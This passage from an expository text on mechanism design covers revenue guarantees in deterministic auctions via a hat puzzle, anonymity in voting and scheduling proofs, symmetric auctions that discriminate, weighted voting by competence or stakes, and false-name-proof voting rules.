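This is a worst case, and the natural auction does much better at other profiles. In the example, it earns as much as the best single price unless the number of high bidders is exactly ten. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, Segal showed that the auction is close to optimal when there are many buyers whose values are drawn independently from the same distribution.

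Sellers who want a revenue guarantee for every profile can use a randomised auction. One such auction splits the bidders into two groups at random and offers each group the price that would earn the most from the other. It is anonymous, and on average it earns at least a fixed share of what the best single price would earn, except when one bidder accounts for most of that revenue.

### Numbering the bidders

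Aggarwal and colleagues show that a deterministic auction can achieve a similar guarantee if it treats bidders differently according to their names. They start from a puzzle in which each player wears a hat of one of several colours and can see every hat except their own. The players all guess their own colour at the same time, following a plan agreed beforehand. With two colours, the aim is for at least half of the players with each colour, rounded down, to guess correctly.

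The hat puzzle resembles an auction because each player must guess the colour of their own hat without seeing it, just as the seller must set each bidder's price without using that bidder's bid. Guessing at random works on average. But if all players follow the same deterministic plan, and it depends only on how many hats of each colour a player sees, some arrangement of hats makes every player wrong, for the same reason as with the switching price.

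A plan that uses the players' numbers can succeed. Ben-Zwi and Newman (2011), in *Optimal Bi-Valued Auctions*, give a formula that takes a simple form for red and blue hats. Each player adds up

- their own number,
- the numbers of all the other players in red hats, and
- the number of lower-numbered players in red hats.

A player guesses red if the sum is even and blue if it is odd.

| Player | Hat | Sum | Guess |
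|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (1) | red | 1 + 3 + 0 = 4 | red (right) |
| Ben (2) | blue | 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 | blue (right) |
| Cleo (3) | red | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | blue (wrong) |
| Dan (4) | blue | 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 | red (wrong) |

Among the players in red, the first two terms always have the same sum and the third rises by one from each player to the next, so their guesses alternate. From one player in blue to the next, with r red hats between them, the first term rises by r + 1 and the third by r. The sum changes by an odd number, so these guesses alternate too.

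To turn the plan into an auction, let a red hat stand for a high value. The seller offers a price of h to bidders who would guess red and a price of 1 to those who would guess blue. About half of the high bidders pay h and the rest pay 1, while about half of the low bidders pay 1. The revenue is roughly the average of what the two single prices would earn, so, apart from rounding, it is at least half of what the better price would earn.

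| High bidders out of 100 (h = 10) | Best single price | Natural auction | Numbered bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 50 | 500 | 500 | 300 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 550 |

The numbered auction has the better guarantee but usually earns less. Ben-Zwi and Newman's full auction combines the advantages of both by using the natural price except when the number of high bidders is close to n/h, where it uses a finer version of the numbering. It falls short of the best single price's revenue by at most order √(nh).

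No strategy-proof auction, even a randomised one, can guarantee a loss of a smaller order. Suppose each bidder independently has a value of h with probability 1/h and otherwise a value of 1. A price of 1 or h earns exactly 1 from each bidder on average, so every strategy-proof auction earns at most n on average. But the number of high bidders often exceeds n/h by about √(n/h), and a single price of h then earns about √(nh) more than n.

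For more than two values, Aggarwal and colleagues convert any random auction into a deterministic one.

1. Round each value down to a power of two, offer only prices that are powers of two, and count only sales at a price equal to the rounded value. This can be done while keeping at least a quarter of the expected revenue.
2. Build a network with one starting point for each bidder and each list of bids that the others might make. The random auction sends one unit of flow from each starting point and divides it among the possible prices according to their probabilities.
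3. By a classic theorem about networks, whole units can flow instead, so that each starting point leads to at most one price. For every profile and every price, the number of correct offers is at least the expected number under the random auction, rounded down.

The rounding in step 3 loses at most one sale at each power of two, for a total loss of less than 2h, where h is now the highest bid. If the random auction earns E on average, the deterministic one therefore always earns at least E/4 − 2h. *Hats, auctions and derandomization* (2015) shows that a deterministic auction can keep asymptotically all of the revenue.

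The network grows exponentially with the number of bidders, so Aggarwal and colleagues also construct an auction that a computer can run quickly. It earns at least a quarter of the revenue from the best single price, minus h.

If the seller then assigns the numbers at random, the auction is anonymous again. Unlike the original random auction, it meets its revenue guarantee for every draw, not only on average.

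### Fewer profiles to check

Theorists also assume anonymity because it makes problems smaller. If voters can submit r different rankings, n voters have rⁿ possible profiles. An anonymous rule depends only on how many voters submit each ranking, and there are C(n + r − 1, n) such tallies.

| Voters | Alternatives | Profiles | Tallies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 14,400 | 7,260 |
| 4 | 4 | 331,776 | 17,550 |
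| 4 | 4, with ties allowed | 31,640,625 | 1,426,425 |
| 11 | 4 | about 1.5 quadrillion | 286,097,760 |

This reduction in size matters for computer-aided proofs. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* bases its theorem on two small cases, one with two voters and five alternatives and the other with four voters and four alternatives. For each case, a program writes a logical formula with one yes-or-no variable for each pair of a tally and a collective ranking that the rule might choose at that tally. The formula's clauses express the conditions on the rule.

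The formula for two voters and five alternatives has 227,880 variables and more than 59 million clauses. A solver needed less than a minute to find that neither formula has a solution. Further arguments extend the result to larger groups. For example, a suitable rule for eight voters would give one for four voters, by having each of them cast two identical ballots. The smallest proof found for a base case considers roughly 200 profiles and fills more than 20 pages, so Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, verified the theorem.

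Brandl and colleagues used neutrality as well as anonymity, which reduced the number of cases in the third row of the table to 60,865. Their computer proof needed only 47 of these, and *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) later gave a hand proof that uses 13 profiles.

Anonymity simplifies the computation in both theorems, but it also restricts which rules they cover. In the theorem where a rule must choose one ranking, the averaging argument does not apply, and semi-dictator rules meet all the conditions except anonymity. Brandl and colleagues allow lotteries, but they require efficiency, and averaging can make an efficient rule inefficient. A rule that follows the voters in a fixed order meets their other conditions.

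In other cases, anonymity only makes a proof easier to write down. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) studies rules that choose a Condorcet winner whenever there is one and that satisfy reinforcement, which means that if two separate groups of voters would choose the same winners, the groups together must choose them too. A computer search showed that these requirements conflict even with at most eight voters. The search did not need to assume anonymity, but the shortest arguments it found without that assumption involve hundreds or thousands of profiles.

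The paper gives a written proof that assumes anonymity. Reinforcement applies only to groups with no members in common, and anonymity removes the need to keep track of who belongs to which group.

Even for anonymous rules, there are sometimes too many tallies to check one at a time. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) proves a theorem that needs profiles with at least eleven voters, and the last row of the table suggests that checking every tally is infeasible at that size.

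### Scheduling jobs on machines

In the scheduling problem, a mechanism assigns jobs to n machines and pays their owners. The aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible, but only the owner knows how long a machine needs for each job. Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen introduced the problem in 1999. They compared a mechanism's finishing time with the earliest possible one and asked how small a ratio a strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee.

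The obvious mechanism gives each job to the machine that can do it fastest and pays the owner the second-shortest time reported. Suppose Ada's machine needs 59 minutes for each of three jobs, while Ben's and Cleo's need 60. Ada gets all three jobs and takes 177 minutes, although the three machines could finish in 60 by doing one job each. With n machines, the mechanism never takes more than n times as long as the best schedule, because it minimises the total working time, and the total under the best schedule is at most n times that schedule's finishing time.

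Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic mechanism guarantees less than n. They proved a lower bound of 2, and a short argument shows why. Suppose Ada and Ben each need an hour for each of three jobs. In a strategy-proof mechanism, the payment Ada can get for each set of jobs depends only on Ben's report, and she gets the set that is best for her. So if her times fall for the jobs she has and rise for the others, she keeps exactly the same jobs.

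1. Suppose Ada gets one job and Ben two. Let her time for her own job fall to zero and her times for the other two rise by a minute. Ben still gets two jobs and takes two hours. If Ada took one of them, both would finish within 61 minutes.
2. Suppose Ada gets all three jobs. Let her time for one fall to zero and her times for the others fall by a minute. She still gets all three and takes 118 minutes. If Ben took one of the longer jobs, both would finish within 60.

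Replacing the minute with smaller and smaller changes brings the ratio arbitrarily close to 2. The proof also works if the mechanism favours Ada or Ben, so it does not need to assume anonymity for two machines.

For more machines, anonymity made the problem much easier. *A New Lower Bound for Deterministic Truthful Scheduling* (2020) reports that Ashlagi, Dobzinski and Lavi proved in 2012 that no anonymous deterministic mechanism guarantees an approximation ratio below n. Averaging could not extend their result to all deterministic mechanisms, because it produces a random one. The general lower bound rose only from 2.61 to 2.75 and then to 3. *The Pareto Frontier of Inefficiency in Mechanism Design* (2018) called the question of whether a non-anonymous mechanism could do better the most prominent open problem in the area.

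In *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*, Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) proved that no deterministic strategy-proof scheduling mechanism can have an approximation ratio below n, the number of machines. Treating the machine owners differently therefore cannot improve the guarantee, whereas numbering the bidders greatly improves the guarantee in auctions with unlimited copies.

Random mechanisms can achieve a ratio below n. In *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling*, Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues (2026) construct a universally truthful mechanism with a ratio of about n/2 for large n. They also prove that no universally truthful mechanism that draws from a discrete distribution guarantees a ratio below about 0.085(n − 1).

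For mechanisms that are truthful only in expectation, the gap is far wider. The best known mechanism guarantees (n + 5)/2, and the best known lower bound is 2 − 1/n. The finishing time does not depend on the owners' names, so all three premises of the averaging argument hold, and anyone trying to close this gap can assume anonymity without loss.

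## Anonymous rules with unequal outcomes

Drawing roles by lot makes the outcomes of a mechanism anonymous, but laws and bylaws more often require the procedure to be the same for everybody. A mechanism is symmetric if every agent has the same messages available and swapping two agents' messages also swaps what they receive and pay (or, in a vote, leaves the outcome unchanged). When the messages are preferences and everyone reports honestly, a symmetric mechanism is an anonymous rule. In other symmetric mechanisms, Ada and Ben may send different messages even when they have the same preferences, and the outcome can then favour one of them.

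### Giving a name

Suppose the government wants to give Ada a head start of 3 in the sale of its licence, but must use a symmetric game. Deb and Pai describe a simple way to do this. Each bidder reports a name and a value. If the names differ, the bidder who reported "Ada" gets the head start. If both report the same name, nobody gets the licence and both pay a fine.

If two bidders swap messages, their results swap too, so the game is symmetric. If Ben expects Ada to give her own name, he does best to give his own, because he would be fined for claiming to be Ada. Ada then gets her head start, so she can win even if Ben values the licence more.

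The game has a second equilibrium, in which each bidder gives the other's name and the head start goes to Ben. Ada therefore has the advantage only if both bidders expect her to have it.

### Sealed bids

A bidder could easily challenge such a game in court, because it makes people reveal who they are. Deb and Pai therefore consider only auctions in which each bidder submits a single number, the highest bid above a reserve wins, and the same formula calculates every bidder's payment from the bids. First-price and second-price auctions have this form, as do auctions that charge losers or pay winners.

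In most discriminatory auctions in the literature, the seller converts each bidder's value into a score, by a rule that differs between bidders, and the highest score wins. A head start, for example, adds a fixed amount to one bidder's value, and Myerson's auction uses virtual values as scores. Deb and Pai prove that a symmetric sealed-bid auction can reproduce almost any mechanism of this kind. The symmetric auction has an equilibrium in which the winner at every combination of values is the same as in the original mechanism, and each bidder pays the same amount on average, given their value.

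In the main example, Ada's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 4, and Ben's anywhere between 1 and 2. A second-price auction always gives the licence to Ada, and with the best common reserve it earns 2. Myerson's auction gives the licence to Ben a quarter of the time and earns 2.17 on average. To reproduce Myerson's auction, the seller sets payments so that bidders find it best to bid their virtual values, which lie between 0 and 4 for Ada and between 0 and 2 for Ben.

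| Own bid b | Rival bids less than 1 | Rival bids 1 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | pay 5b/2 + b²/4 | receive b/2 |
| More than 2 | pay 2.5 | pay 2.5 |

The formula does not depend on bidders' names and applies to winners and losers alike. Anyone who bids 1 pays 2.75 if the rival bids less than 1 and otherwise receives 0.5. Ben bids less than 1 half of the time, so Ada pays 1.125 on average when she bids 1. Ada bids less than 1 only a quarter of the time, so Ben pays 0.3125 on average when he bids 1. Myerson's auction requires these average payments.

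The same bid has a different expected price for each bidder, because each faces a different rival. For every bid that both might make, the seller must choose two payments that give each bidder the required average payment. Such payments always exist if the chance of a low rival bid differs between the bidders. Nobody gains by bidding anything else, since a different bid amounts to claiming a different value in Myerson's auction. The proof for more than two bidders is much harder, but it uses the same difference.

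Economists had thought this impossible. In 1981 John Riley and William Samuelson wrote that an optimal auction for unequal bidders violates buyer anonymity.

### The exceptions

The construction fails only if two bidders' bids have the same distribution but the seller wants them to pay different amounts on average for the same bid. Suppose Ada's value lies between 0 and 1, Ben's lies between 1 and 2, and the seller wants to give Ada a head start of exactly 1. Both scores are then spread evenly over the same interval. At the midpoint of that interval, each bidder wins half of the time, and Ada should pay 0.125 on average and Ben 0.625. But they face identical competition, so under an anonymous formula they must pay the same amount on average.

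Such cases are rare, but this one matters, because a head start that exactly offsets a disadvantage is what Deb and Pai call an "ideal" affirmative action policy. A head start of 0.99 avoids the problem in theory, but the two distributions of bids are then almost the same, and the formula has to rely on the tiny difference between them. For a mid-range bid, the payment must vary by more than 50 depending on the rival's bid, although neither bidder values the licence at more than 2. A seller could therefore do less with real bidders than the theorem suggests, because they could refuse such terms or be unable to pay.

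### Limits that restrain the seller

Deb and Pai also ask which additional rules would make discrimination harder. Each of the following prevents the seller from running the optimal auction in their main example.

- Losers neither pay nor receive anything. A bid of 2 beats all of Ben's bids but only half of Ada's, and the bids it beats range evenly from 0 to 2 in both cases. Ada's average payment for this bid must then be twice Ben's, but the optimal auction requires 2.5 from her and 0.75 from him.
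- A bidder's payment never falls when the rival bids more. Ben faces higher bids than Ada does, so he must pay at least as much as she does for the same bid. The optimal auction requires Ada to pay more.
- Nobody ever pays more than their value. Ada bids 2 when her value is 3, and Ben bids 2 when his is 2. The payment for this bid can therefore never exceed 2, but the optimal auction requires 2.5 from Ada.

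A seller can usually get round the ban on charging or paying losers by slightly changing how the auction treats the lowest bids, so Deb and Pai suggest also forbidding payments to winners. They show that small changes to a mechanism do not generally get round the second limit. Requiring payments to change continuously with the bids restrains the seller only in special cases. For example, if the optimal auction gives a whole range of Ada's values the same score, a rival with that score could bid slightly more and beat Ada at every value in that range for almost no extra cost.

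The seller can also choose at random among several symmetric auctions before announcing one. This makes some of the exceptions achievable, but not the head start of exactly 1.

### Why strategy-proofness matters

All these constructions rely on Bayes–Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's message is the best on average, given shared beliefs about the others' preferences and how they will play. Azrieli and Jain (2018), in *Symmetric mechanism design*, study symmetric mechanisms in general, with applications to voting and assigning indivisible objects. They find that symmetry typically restricts outcomes very little in this kind of equilibrium. They also show that one type of symmetric mechanism can achieve whatever any symmetric mechanism can, so it is enough to check that type.

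The result changes if every agent must have a dominant message, meaning one that is best whatever the others send. Azrieli and Jain conclude that symmetric mechanisms can then produce only anonymous rules. The basic reason is that an agent's best message depends on their preferences and not on who the rivals are. If Ada and Ben swap preferences, they also swap messages, and by symmetry they swap outcomes. In the game with names, Ben has no dominant message because his best choice of name depends on the name Ada gives.

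This reasoning assumes that people with the same preferences send the same message, but they may not if several messages are equally good for them. Suppose a seller of recordings lets each of two buyers, Ada and Ben, tick a box that raises the other's price from 1 to 2. Ticking doesn't affect the buyer who does it, so both choices are dominant. If Ben ticks the box and Ada does not, she pays 2 and he pays 1, although the game is symmetric. Chen and Knyazev (2023) also discuss strategy-proofness in a comment on Azrieli and Jain's paper.

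Without strategy-proofness, a rule that is anonymous in the reported preferences can still give voters unequal influence. In *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025) give an example in which three voters decide on a project. Ada and Ben each value it at 10 or −100, and Cleo values it at 1 or −1, with both values equally likely for each voter. Among anonymous rules that count only votes for and against, the best one requires unanimity and gives the voters an average total gain of 2.625.

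Under their alternative, people report the values themselves. The project goes ahead if all three reports are positive, or if they are 10, 10 and −1 in any order. It also goes ahead for two combinations that never occur when everyone is honest, namely 1, 1, −100 and three reports of −100. With honest reports, the project goes ahead exactly when Ada and Ben both want it, whatever Cleo wants. The average gain is 5.

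The two odd combinations ensure that nobody gains by lying. Whatever Cleo reports, the chance of approval is a quarter. If Ada reports any positive value, the chance is a half, and if she reports any negative value, it is zero, so she cannot gain by exaggerating. These incentives depend on exact probabilities that everybody knows. Azrieli and colleagues note that requiring strategy-proofness would rule out such mechanisms, and they prove that with two voters a quota rule is always at least as good.

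### The same options for everyone

Another approach compares the outcomes each person could have reached. Barlo, Dalkıran and Dönmez (2023), in *Anonymous Implementation*, assume that the agents know each other's preferences but the planner does not. They accept a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own message, if everybody could reach the same set of outcomes by such a change. Symmetric games can have equilibria that don't meet this condition. In a version of their example with three sites, Ada picks a row and Ben picks a column.

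| | Ben picks 1 | Ben picks 2 | Ben picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada picks 1** | harbour | station | harbour |
| **Ada picks 2** | station | station | harbour |
| **Ada picks 3** | harbour | harbour | park |

The game is symmetric, since swapping the players' choices never changes the site. Suppose Ada likes the harbour and the park equally and the station least, while Ben likes the station best and the other two equally. If Ada picks 3 and Ben picks 2, the harbour wins and neither can do better by changing only their own choice. But only Ada could have brought about the station, Ben's favourite, by choosing differently. If both pick 3, the park wins, and each could have reached only the harbour or the park.

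Barlo and colleagues show that some goals are achievable if only equilibria with equal options count, but not if all Nash equilibria count. The gain is limited because the game doesn't prevent Ada and Ben from ending up in an equilibrium with unequal options.

Equal options also make it impossible to implement the rule that accepts every efficient site. Suppose Ada ranks the harbour first and Ben ranks it last. The harbour is efficient, so some equilibrium with equal options must lead to it. Ben would choose any other site available to him, so the harbour must be the only option for both. But if neither can change the outcome, the same strategies remain an equilibrium whatever their preferences, so the harbour could still be chosen when both prefer the park and it is no longer efficient.

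### Auctions that do not discriminate

One can require that an auction's outcomes not discriminate, instead of regulating its form. Chen and Knyazev showed that the best auction under this requirement is a second-price auction whose reserve depends on the losing bids, and that it earns strictly more than any second-price auction with a fixed reserve when the seller expects the bidders' values to differ.

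Suppose Ada's value is 1 or 4 and Ben's is 2 or 10, with equal chances. The best fixed reserve is 10, which earns 5 on average. The seller can earn an average of 6, as much as in Myerson's auction, by setting the reserve at 4 after a losing bid of 2 and at 10 after a losing bid of 1 or 4. This rule doesn't use names, but only Ben bids 2, so a losing bid of 2 reveals that the winner is Ada. In effect, Ada faces a reserve of 4 and Ben a reserve of 10. Even an anonymous, strategy-proof rule can charge people according to who they are when the bids reveal their identities.

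*Imitation Perfection* (Mass, Fugger and colleagues, 2020) responds to Deb and Pai with a simple rule for procurement. The rule ensures that, in every equilibrium, bidders with the same value and the same distribution of values have the same expected gain. Symmetric rules alone do not ensure this. Suppose Ada's and Ben's values are both uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the seller gives Ada a head start of 0.2, their bids differ in distribution, so Deb and Pai's theorem applies. The resulting symmetric auction has one equilibrium that favours Ada and another, with the roles reversed, that favours Ben. Imitation perfection excludes both equilibria, but its guarantee does not cover bidders with different distributions of values.

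Finster, Loiseau and colleagues (2024), in *Equitable Auctions*, judge auctions for several units by how equally the bidders share the realised gains. By this standard, a uniform price is best when the units are worth the same to everybody, but charging winners their own bids is preferable under standard assumptions when values are purely private. Requiring one format for every sale would therefore sometimes make the gains less equal.

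### What a legal demand for anonymity secures

California's Proposition 209 and Michigan's Proposal 2 prohibit preferential treatment by race, sex or ethnicity in government procurement. Bidders have also successfully challenged schemes that openly favoured certain groups, as in the US Supreme Court case *Adarand Constructors v. Pena* (1995). According to Deb and Pai, the main policy response has been to suggest that public bodies use anonymous auctions.

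Some economists opposed equal treatment because it can cost the public money. Preston McAfee and John McMillan argued in 1989 that a government could lower its costs by discriminating among suppliers, although an international procurement agreement of 1981 required equal treatment of domestic and foreign firms. Ian Ayres and Peter Cramton argued in 1996 that subsidising minority-owned or local firms could raise the revenue from licence auctions. Deb and Pai's theorem weakens these objections, since a government could in principle obtain the same gains from a symmetric auction. For the same reason, anonymity alone is a weak safeguard against favouritism by officials.

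Equal treatment may not cost the seller much revenue. *On Discrimination in Auctions with Endogenous Entry* shows that when bidders decide whether to take part, a revenue-maximising seller should not discriminate among those who enter, but should favour them over bidders who always take part. Arozamena, Shunda and Weinschelbaum (2012) find conditions under which banning discrimination raises revenue when the seller cares about the welfare of some bidders.

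An anonymous format guarantees that two people who make the same bid against the same competing bids pay the same price and have the same chance of winning. It does not ensure that they face the same competition, that they pay the same on average, or that the licence goes to whoever values it most. A seller who wants to exploit these gaps needs good forecasts of each bidder's values, bidders who share those forecasts, and usually an unfamiliar payment formula. Regulators can therefore do more to protect bidders by requiring a familiar strategy-proof format, such as a second-price auction with a fixed reserve, than by requiring symmetry alone.

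Even then, the seller still decides what to sell. In spectrum auctions, for example, small blocks of bandwidth suit established companies that want to add to what they have, whereas a new company needs several blocks to start a service. The seller can therefore favour one group by choosing the size of the blocks before bidding starts.

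## Fairness, unknown identities and justified inequality

Public bodies demand anonymous auctions to prevent favouritism. Theorists who assume anonymity often give a similar reason, that a fair rule should not depend on people's names. Another, practical reason is that whoever runs an online vote may not know who sent which ballot. These are reasons for a group to want an anonymous rule, unlike the convenience of having fewer profiles to check.

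### The fairness argument

The argument from fairness has three premises.

1. A rule should treat two agents differently only if they differ in some relevant respect.
2. Having different names is not a relevant difference.
3. When two agents exchange reports, nothing changes except which name goes with which report.

If all three are true, the exchange should not change the outcome, which is what anonymity requires. May's remark that the condition was usually called equality fits this reasoning, as does the slogan "one person, one vote".

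The third premise is the weak one. Suppose Ada is an engineer who has surveyed both sites for the library, while Ben has seen neither. If Ada votes for the harbour and Ben for the park, the better-informed vote is for the harbour. If they exchange votes, it is for the park. This difference is relevant, but a rule that receives only votes can take it into account only by using names. Names can also stand for seniority, a prior claim of the kind that sequential allotment rules respect, or how much a person has at stake. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the reports contain every relevant fact about the agents.

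Another version of the argument appeals to the rule people would choose if they did not know who they were going to be. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi proposed that a person in this position should assume an equal chance of being anyone. She then has no reason to prefer a rule that gives Ada two votes to one that gives Ben two, but this indifference does not mean that she prefers an equal rule. If she knows that one of the three members is an engineer, she may want the engineer to have more votes, whoever that turns out to be.

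### Unequal competence

Suppose all three members want the better site and disagree only about which one it is. Each site is equally likely to be better. Ada judges correctly with probability 0.9, and Ben and Cleo each do so with probability 0.6, all independently. Ada votes for the harbour, and the other two vote for the park.

1. If the harbour is better, Ada is right and the others are wrong. The probability of these votes is then 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144.
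2. If the park is better, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.
3. The harbour is therefore four times as likely to be the better site, and the committee should choose it.

The same calculation works for any group. Ada's odds of being right are 0.9/0.1 = 9, and Ben's and Cleo's are 1.5 each. The group should choose the side whose members' odds have the larger product, so when Ada disagrees with the other two, it should follow her, because 9 is greater than 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the best rule is a weighted majority in which a member who is right with probability p has the weight log(p/(1 − p)). Ada's weight is 2.20, and Ben and Cleo have 0.41 each.

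Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, extend this to members who make one kind of error more often than the other, such as a doctor who tends to over-diagnose a disease. A member who rejects a good proposal with probability α and accepts a bad one with probability β gets the weight log((1 − α)(1 − β)/(αβ)). The prior probabilities and the severity of the two errors affect only the total weight a proposal needs to pass.

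Unequal competence does not always justify unequal votes. The table keeps Ben and Cleo at 0.6 and varies Ada's competence.

| Ada's chance of being right | Chance that a simple majority is right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% |
| 65% | 67.2% |
| 70% | 69.6% |
| 90% | 79.2% |

Letting Ada decide alone is better only in the last two rows, because her odds of being right must exceed 2.25, a probability of about 69 per cent. Below that, she has the largest weight but cannot outweigh the other two together, so the weighted rule gives the same results as simple majority. An expert who is right 90 per cent of the time outweighs five colleagues who are right 60 per cent of the time, but not six.

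Someone who did not know which member she was would let Ada decide in the last row, because every member gains when the committee chooses the better site. So in this case, not knowing one's own identity supports an unequal rule.

Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich also ask what happens if the rule has to be anonymous anyway, for example because members want their votes to stay confidential. Members can then compensate by voting against their own judgement. Suppose two members are right two thirds of the time and the third is always right. If everybody votes honestly, the majority is right with probability 8/9. If one of the weaker members always votes for the harbour and the other always for the park, their votes cancel and the third member decides, so the committee is always right. The two have to coordinate, because if only one of them does this and the other votes honestly, the probability falls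 to 5/6. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that the best quota is the same whether all, some or none of the members vote strategically.

The weaker members could also ask the expert before voting, but Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich point out that people may be reluctant to voice unpopular views and that intuitions based on experience are hard to pass on.

Weighting votes by competence depends on two conditions that often fail. The first is that somebody can estimate each member's competence accurately. If the committee lets Ada decide because it believes she is right 90 per cent of the time, but her judgement is no better than a coin toss, it will be right half of the time instead of 60 per cent of the time under majority rule. The second is that the members want the same thing. John Stuart Mill proposed in 1861 to give extra votes to educated citizens, but voters in a national election differ in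 their interests as well as their judgement, so the extra votes would also advance the interests of the educated at the expense of others.

### Unequal stakes

Suppose now that the members have different tastes. Ada lives nearby and gains 5 if her preferred site wins, while Ben and Cleo live further away and each gain 2 if their own preferred site wins. Each member is equally likely to prefer either site, independently of the others. Under simple majority, each member's preferred site wins with probability 3/4, so the average total gain is 0.75 × 9 = 6.75. If Ada decides alone, her preferred site always wins and each of the others gets theirs half of the time, so the average total gain is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7.

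A person with an equal chance of being any of the three would choose the second rule. But Ben and Cleo know who they are, and the rule leaves each of them 0.5 worse off on average. They can reasonably object that Ada's gain of 1.25 does not compensate them. The case for weighting by stakes depends on adding up gains across people, unlike the case for weighting by competence, where everyone benefits from the better decision.

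The committee might prefer to ask how much each member cares about a particular decision. Without payments, everybody would then claim the largest stake possible. Azrieli and Kim showed in 2014 that, with two alternatives and private, independent stakes, a weighted majority rule gives the highest average total gain among rules that give nobody a reason to lie. Each voter's weight is based on what they gain on average from getting their way. If Ada's stake is either 1 or 9 with equal chances, her weight is based on the average of 5, even when her stake is 1.

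### Putting the facts into the reports

Defenders of anonymity can reply that reports should include relevant facts. In a company where each share carries one vote, a report could consist of a shareholder's vote and the number of shares they hold. If two shareholders exchange both, the result stays the same. The rule is then anonymous and applies the same formula to everybody, although large shareholders have more influence than small ones. Including the relevant facts makes the third premise of the fairness argument true.

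But this makes anonymity a much weaker condition. For a committee of three, 45 rules are neutral and positively responsive, and May's theorem singles out simple majority by adding anonymity. Suppose reports also include seniority. If all three members differ in seniority, any of the 45 rules is possible, because no two members are in the same position. If Ben and Cleo have equal seniority and Ada does not, five rules remain:

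- Ada wins even if both of the others oppose her.
- Ada ties with the other two together.
- Ada prevails over either of them alone but loses to both.
- Simple majority.
- Ada loses to either of them alone.

Only if all three have equal seniority does simple majority remain as the sole rule.

In the extreme case, anonymity excludes no rules. If a report may include the fact "is called Ada", even a rule that gives Ada two votes is anonymous. Somebody must therefore decide which facts reports may include, and the formal condition does not specify them.

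Justifying unequal influence also requires knowing the relevant facts about each person. A company knows how many shares each person owns, and an employer knows who joined first. Competence and stakes are harder to establish, and people have reasons to exaggerate both. The fairness argument justifies equal influence for people who are alike in every relevant respect. It justifies full anonymity where there are no relevant differences, or where nobody can be trusted to identify them. The lack of a trusted judge is probably the better defence of equal votes in public elections, because whoever assigned the weights would have an interest in the result.

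### Unknown identities

The argument from information is that a voting rule can use only what the organiser can observe. If an online poll accepts ballots from email accounts that the organiser cannot link to people, the result can depend only on the ballots and not on who sent them, so the rule has to be anonymous.

An organiser who cannot link accounts to people cannot tell whether two accounts belong to the same person. Anonymity is defined for a given list of agents, but this organiser knows only the number of accounts. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) give a simple example in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*. If one person prefers the harbour and two prefer the park, the first can open two more accounts and win a majority vote by three to two. They also cite the global vote on the "New Seven Wonders of the World", in which internet voters needed only an email address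 and could buy extra votes.

Extra identities can help bidders too. Suppose a government sells two licences in a generalised Vickrey auction, which maximises the total value of the bids and charges each winner the smallest bid that would still have won. Ada values the pair at 100 and Ben values it at 80, and a single licence is worth nothing to either of them. If both bid honestly, Ben loses. If Ben instead enters under two names and bids 80 for one licence under each, both names win. Each pays 20, because a bid of 20 together with the other bid of 80 would have matched Ada's 100. Ben gets the pair for 40, although Ada values it more.

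Public elections avoid the problem by checking identities before people vote. An official ticks each voter off a register, and the voter then puts an anonymous ballot in a box. Nobody can link the ballots to the voters, but the register ensures that each ballot comes from a different person. Majority rule needs this check as much as it needs anonymity. Conitzer's *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* proposes a more limited check, which tests only whether certain groups of reports come from different people and discards some reports if they do not.

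### Neutral rules that resist false names

Without a check on voters' identities, the rule itself must remove the incentive to use several. A rule is false-name-proof if no voter ever benefits from casting additional votes, and it satisfies participation if no voter ever benefits from staying away. Conitzer calls an anonymous rule with both properties anonymity-proof. He found all the neutral rules of this kind, including randomised ones.

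With two sites, the argument is short.

1. Suppose the harbour has at least one vote. One more vote for it must not raise its chance of winning, since otherwise one of its supporters would gain by voting twice. By participation, one more vote must not lower its chance either. So all votes for the harbour after the first have no effect.
2. The same is true of the park.
3. If both sites have at least one vote, the harbour's chance is therefore the same as when each has exactly one. By neutrality, that chance is one half.

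A rule can respond to the votes only when they all go to one site. The most responsive choice is the unanimity rule, which chooses a site if it has all the votes and otherwise chooses by coin toss, so each site has an even chance even when the vote is 100 to one.

Conitzer proved that, for three or more alternatives, every neutral anonymity-proof rule works as follows. With some fixed probability, it ignores the votes and picks an alternative at random. Otherwise it draws two alternatives at random and applies the unanimity rule to them. Suppose the fixed probability is zero and 100 people all rank the harbour first, the park second and the station third. The harbour wins with probability 2/3 and the park with probability 1/3, although nobody prefers the park to the harbour. If one more voter ranks the park first, the harbour second and the station third, the harbour and the park become equally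 likely to win.

These rules are a small subset of the strategy-proof rules that Gibbard found. Drawing one ballot at random is not among them, for example, because casting extra ballots raises a voter's chance of having one drawn. If Ada is one of three voters and casts two extra ballots, her chance rises from 1/3 to 3/5.

The result changes if voting more than once has a small cost. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, assume that voters gain 1 if their favourite of two alternatives wins and that each vote after the first costs them c. Under the best neutral rule, an alternative with all the votes is certain to win. Otherwise the leader wins with probability one half plus c times its lead in votes, capped at 1. If c is 0.15, a lead of one vote gives a 65 per cent chance of winning and a lead of four votes makes the win certain. An extra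 vote raises a voter's chance of getting their favourite by at most 0.15, which is no more than it costs. In a large electorate the lead is almost always big enough to make the win certain, so the probability that the majority's favourite wins tends to one as the electorate grows.

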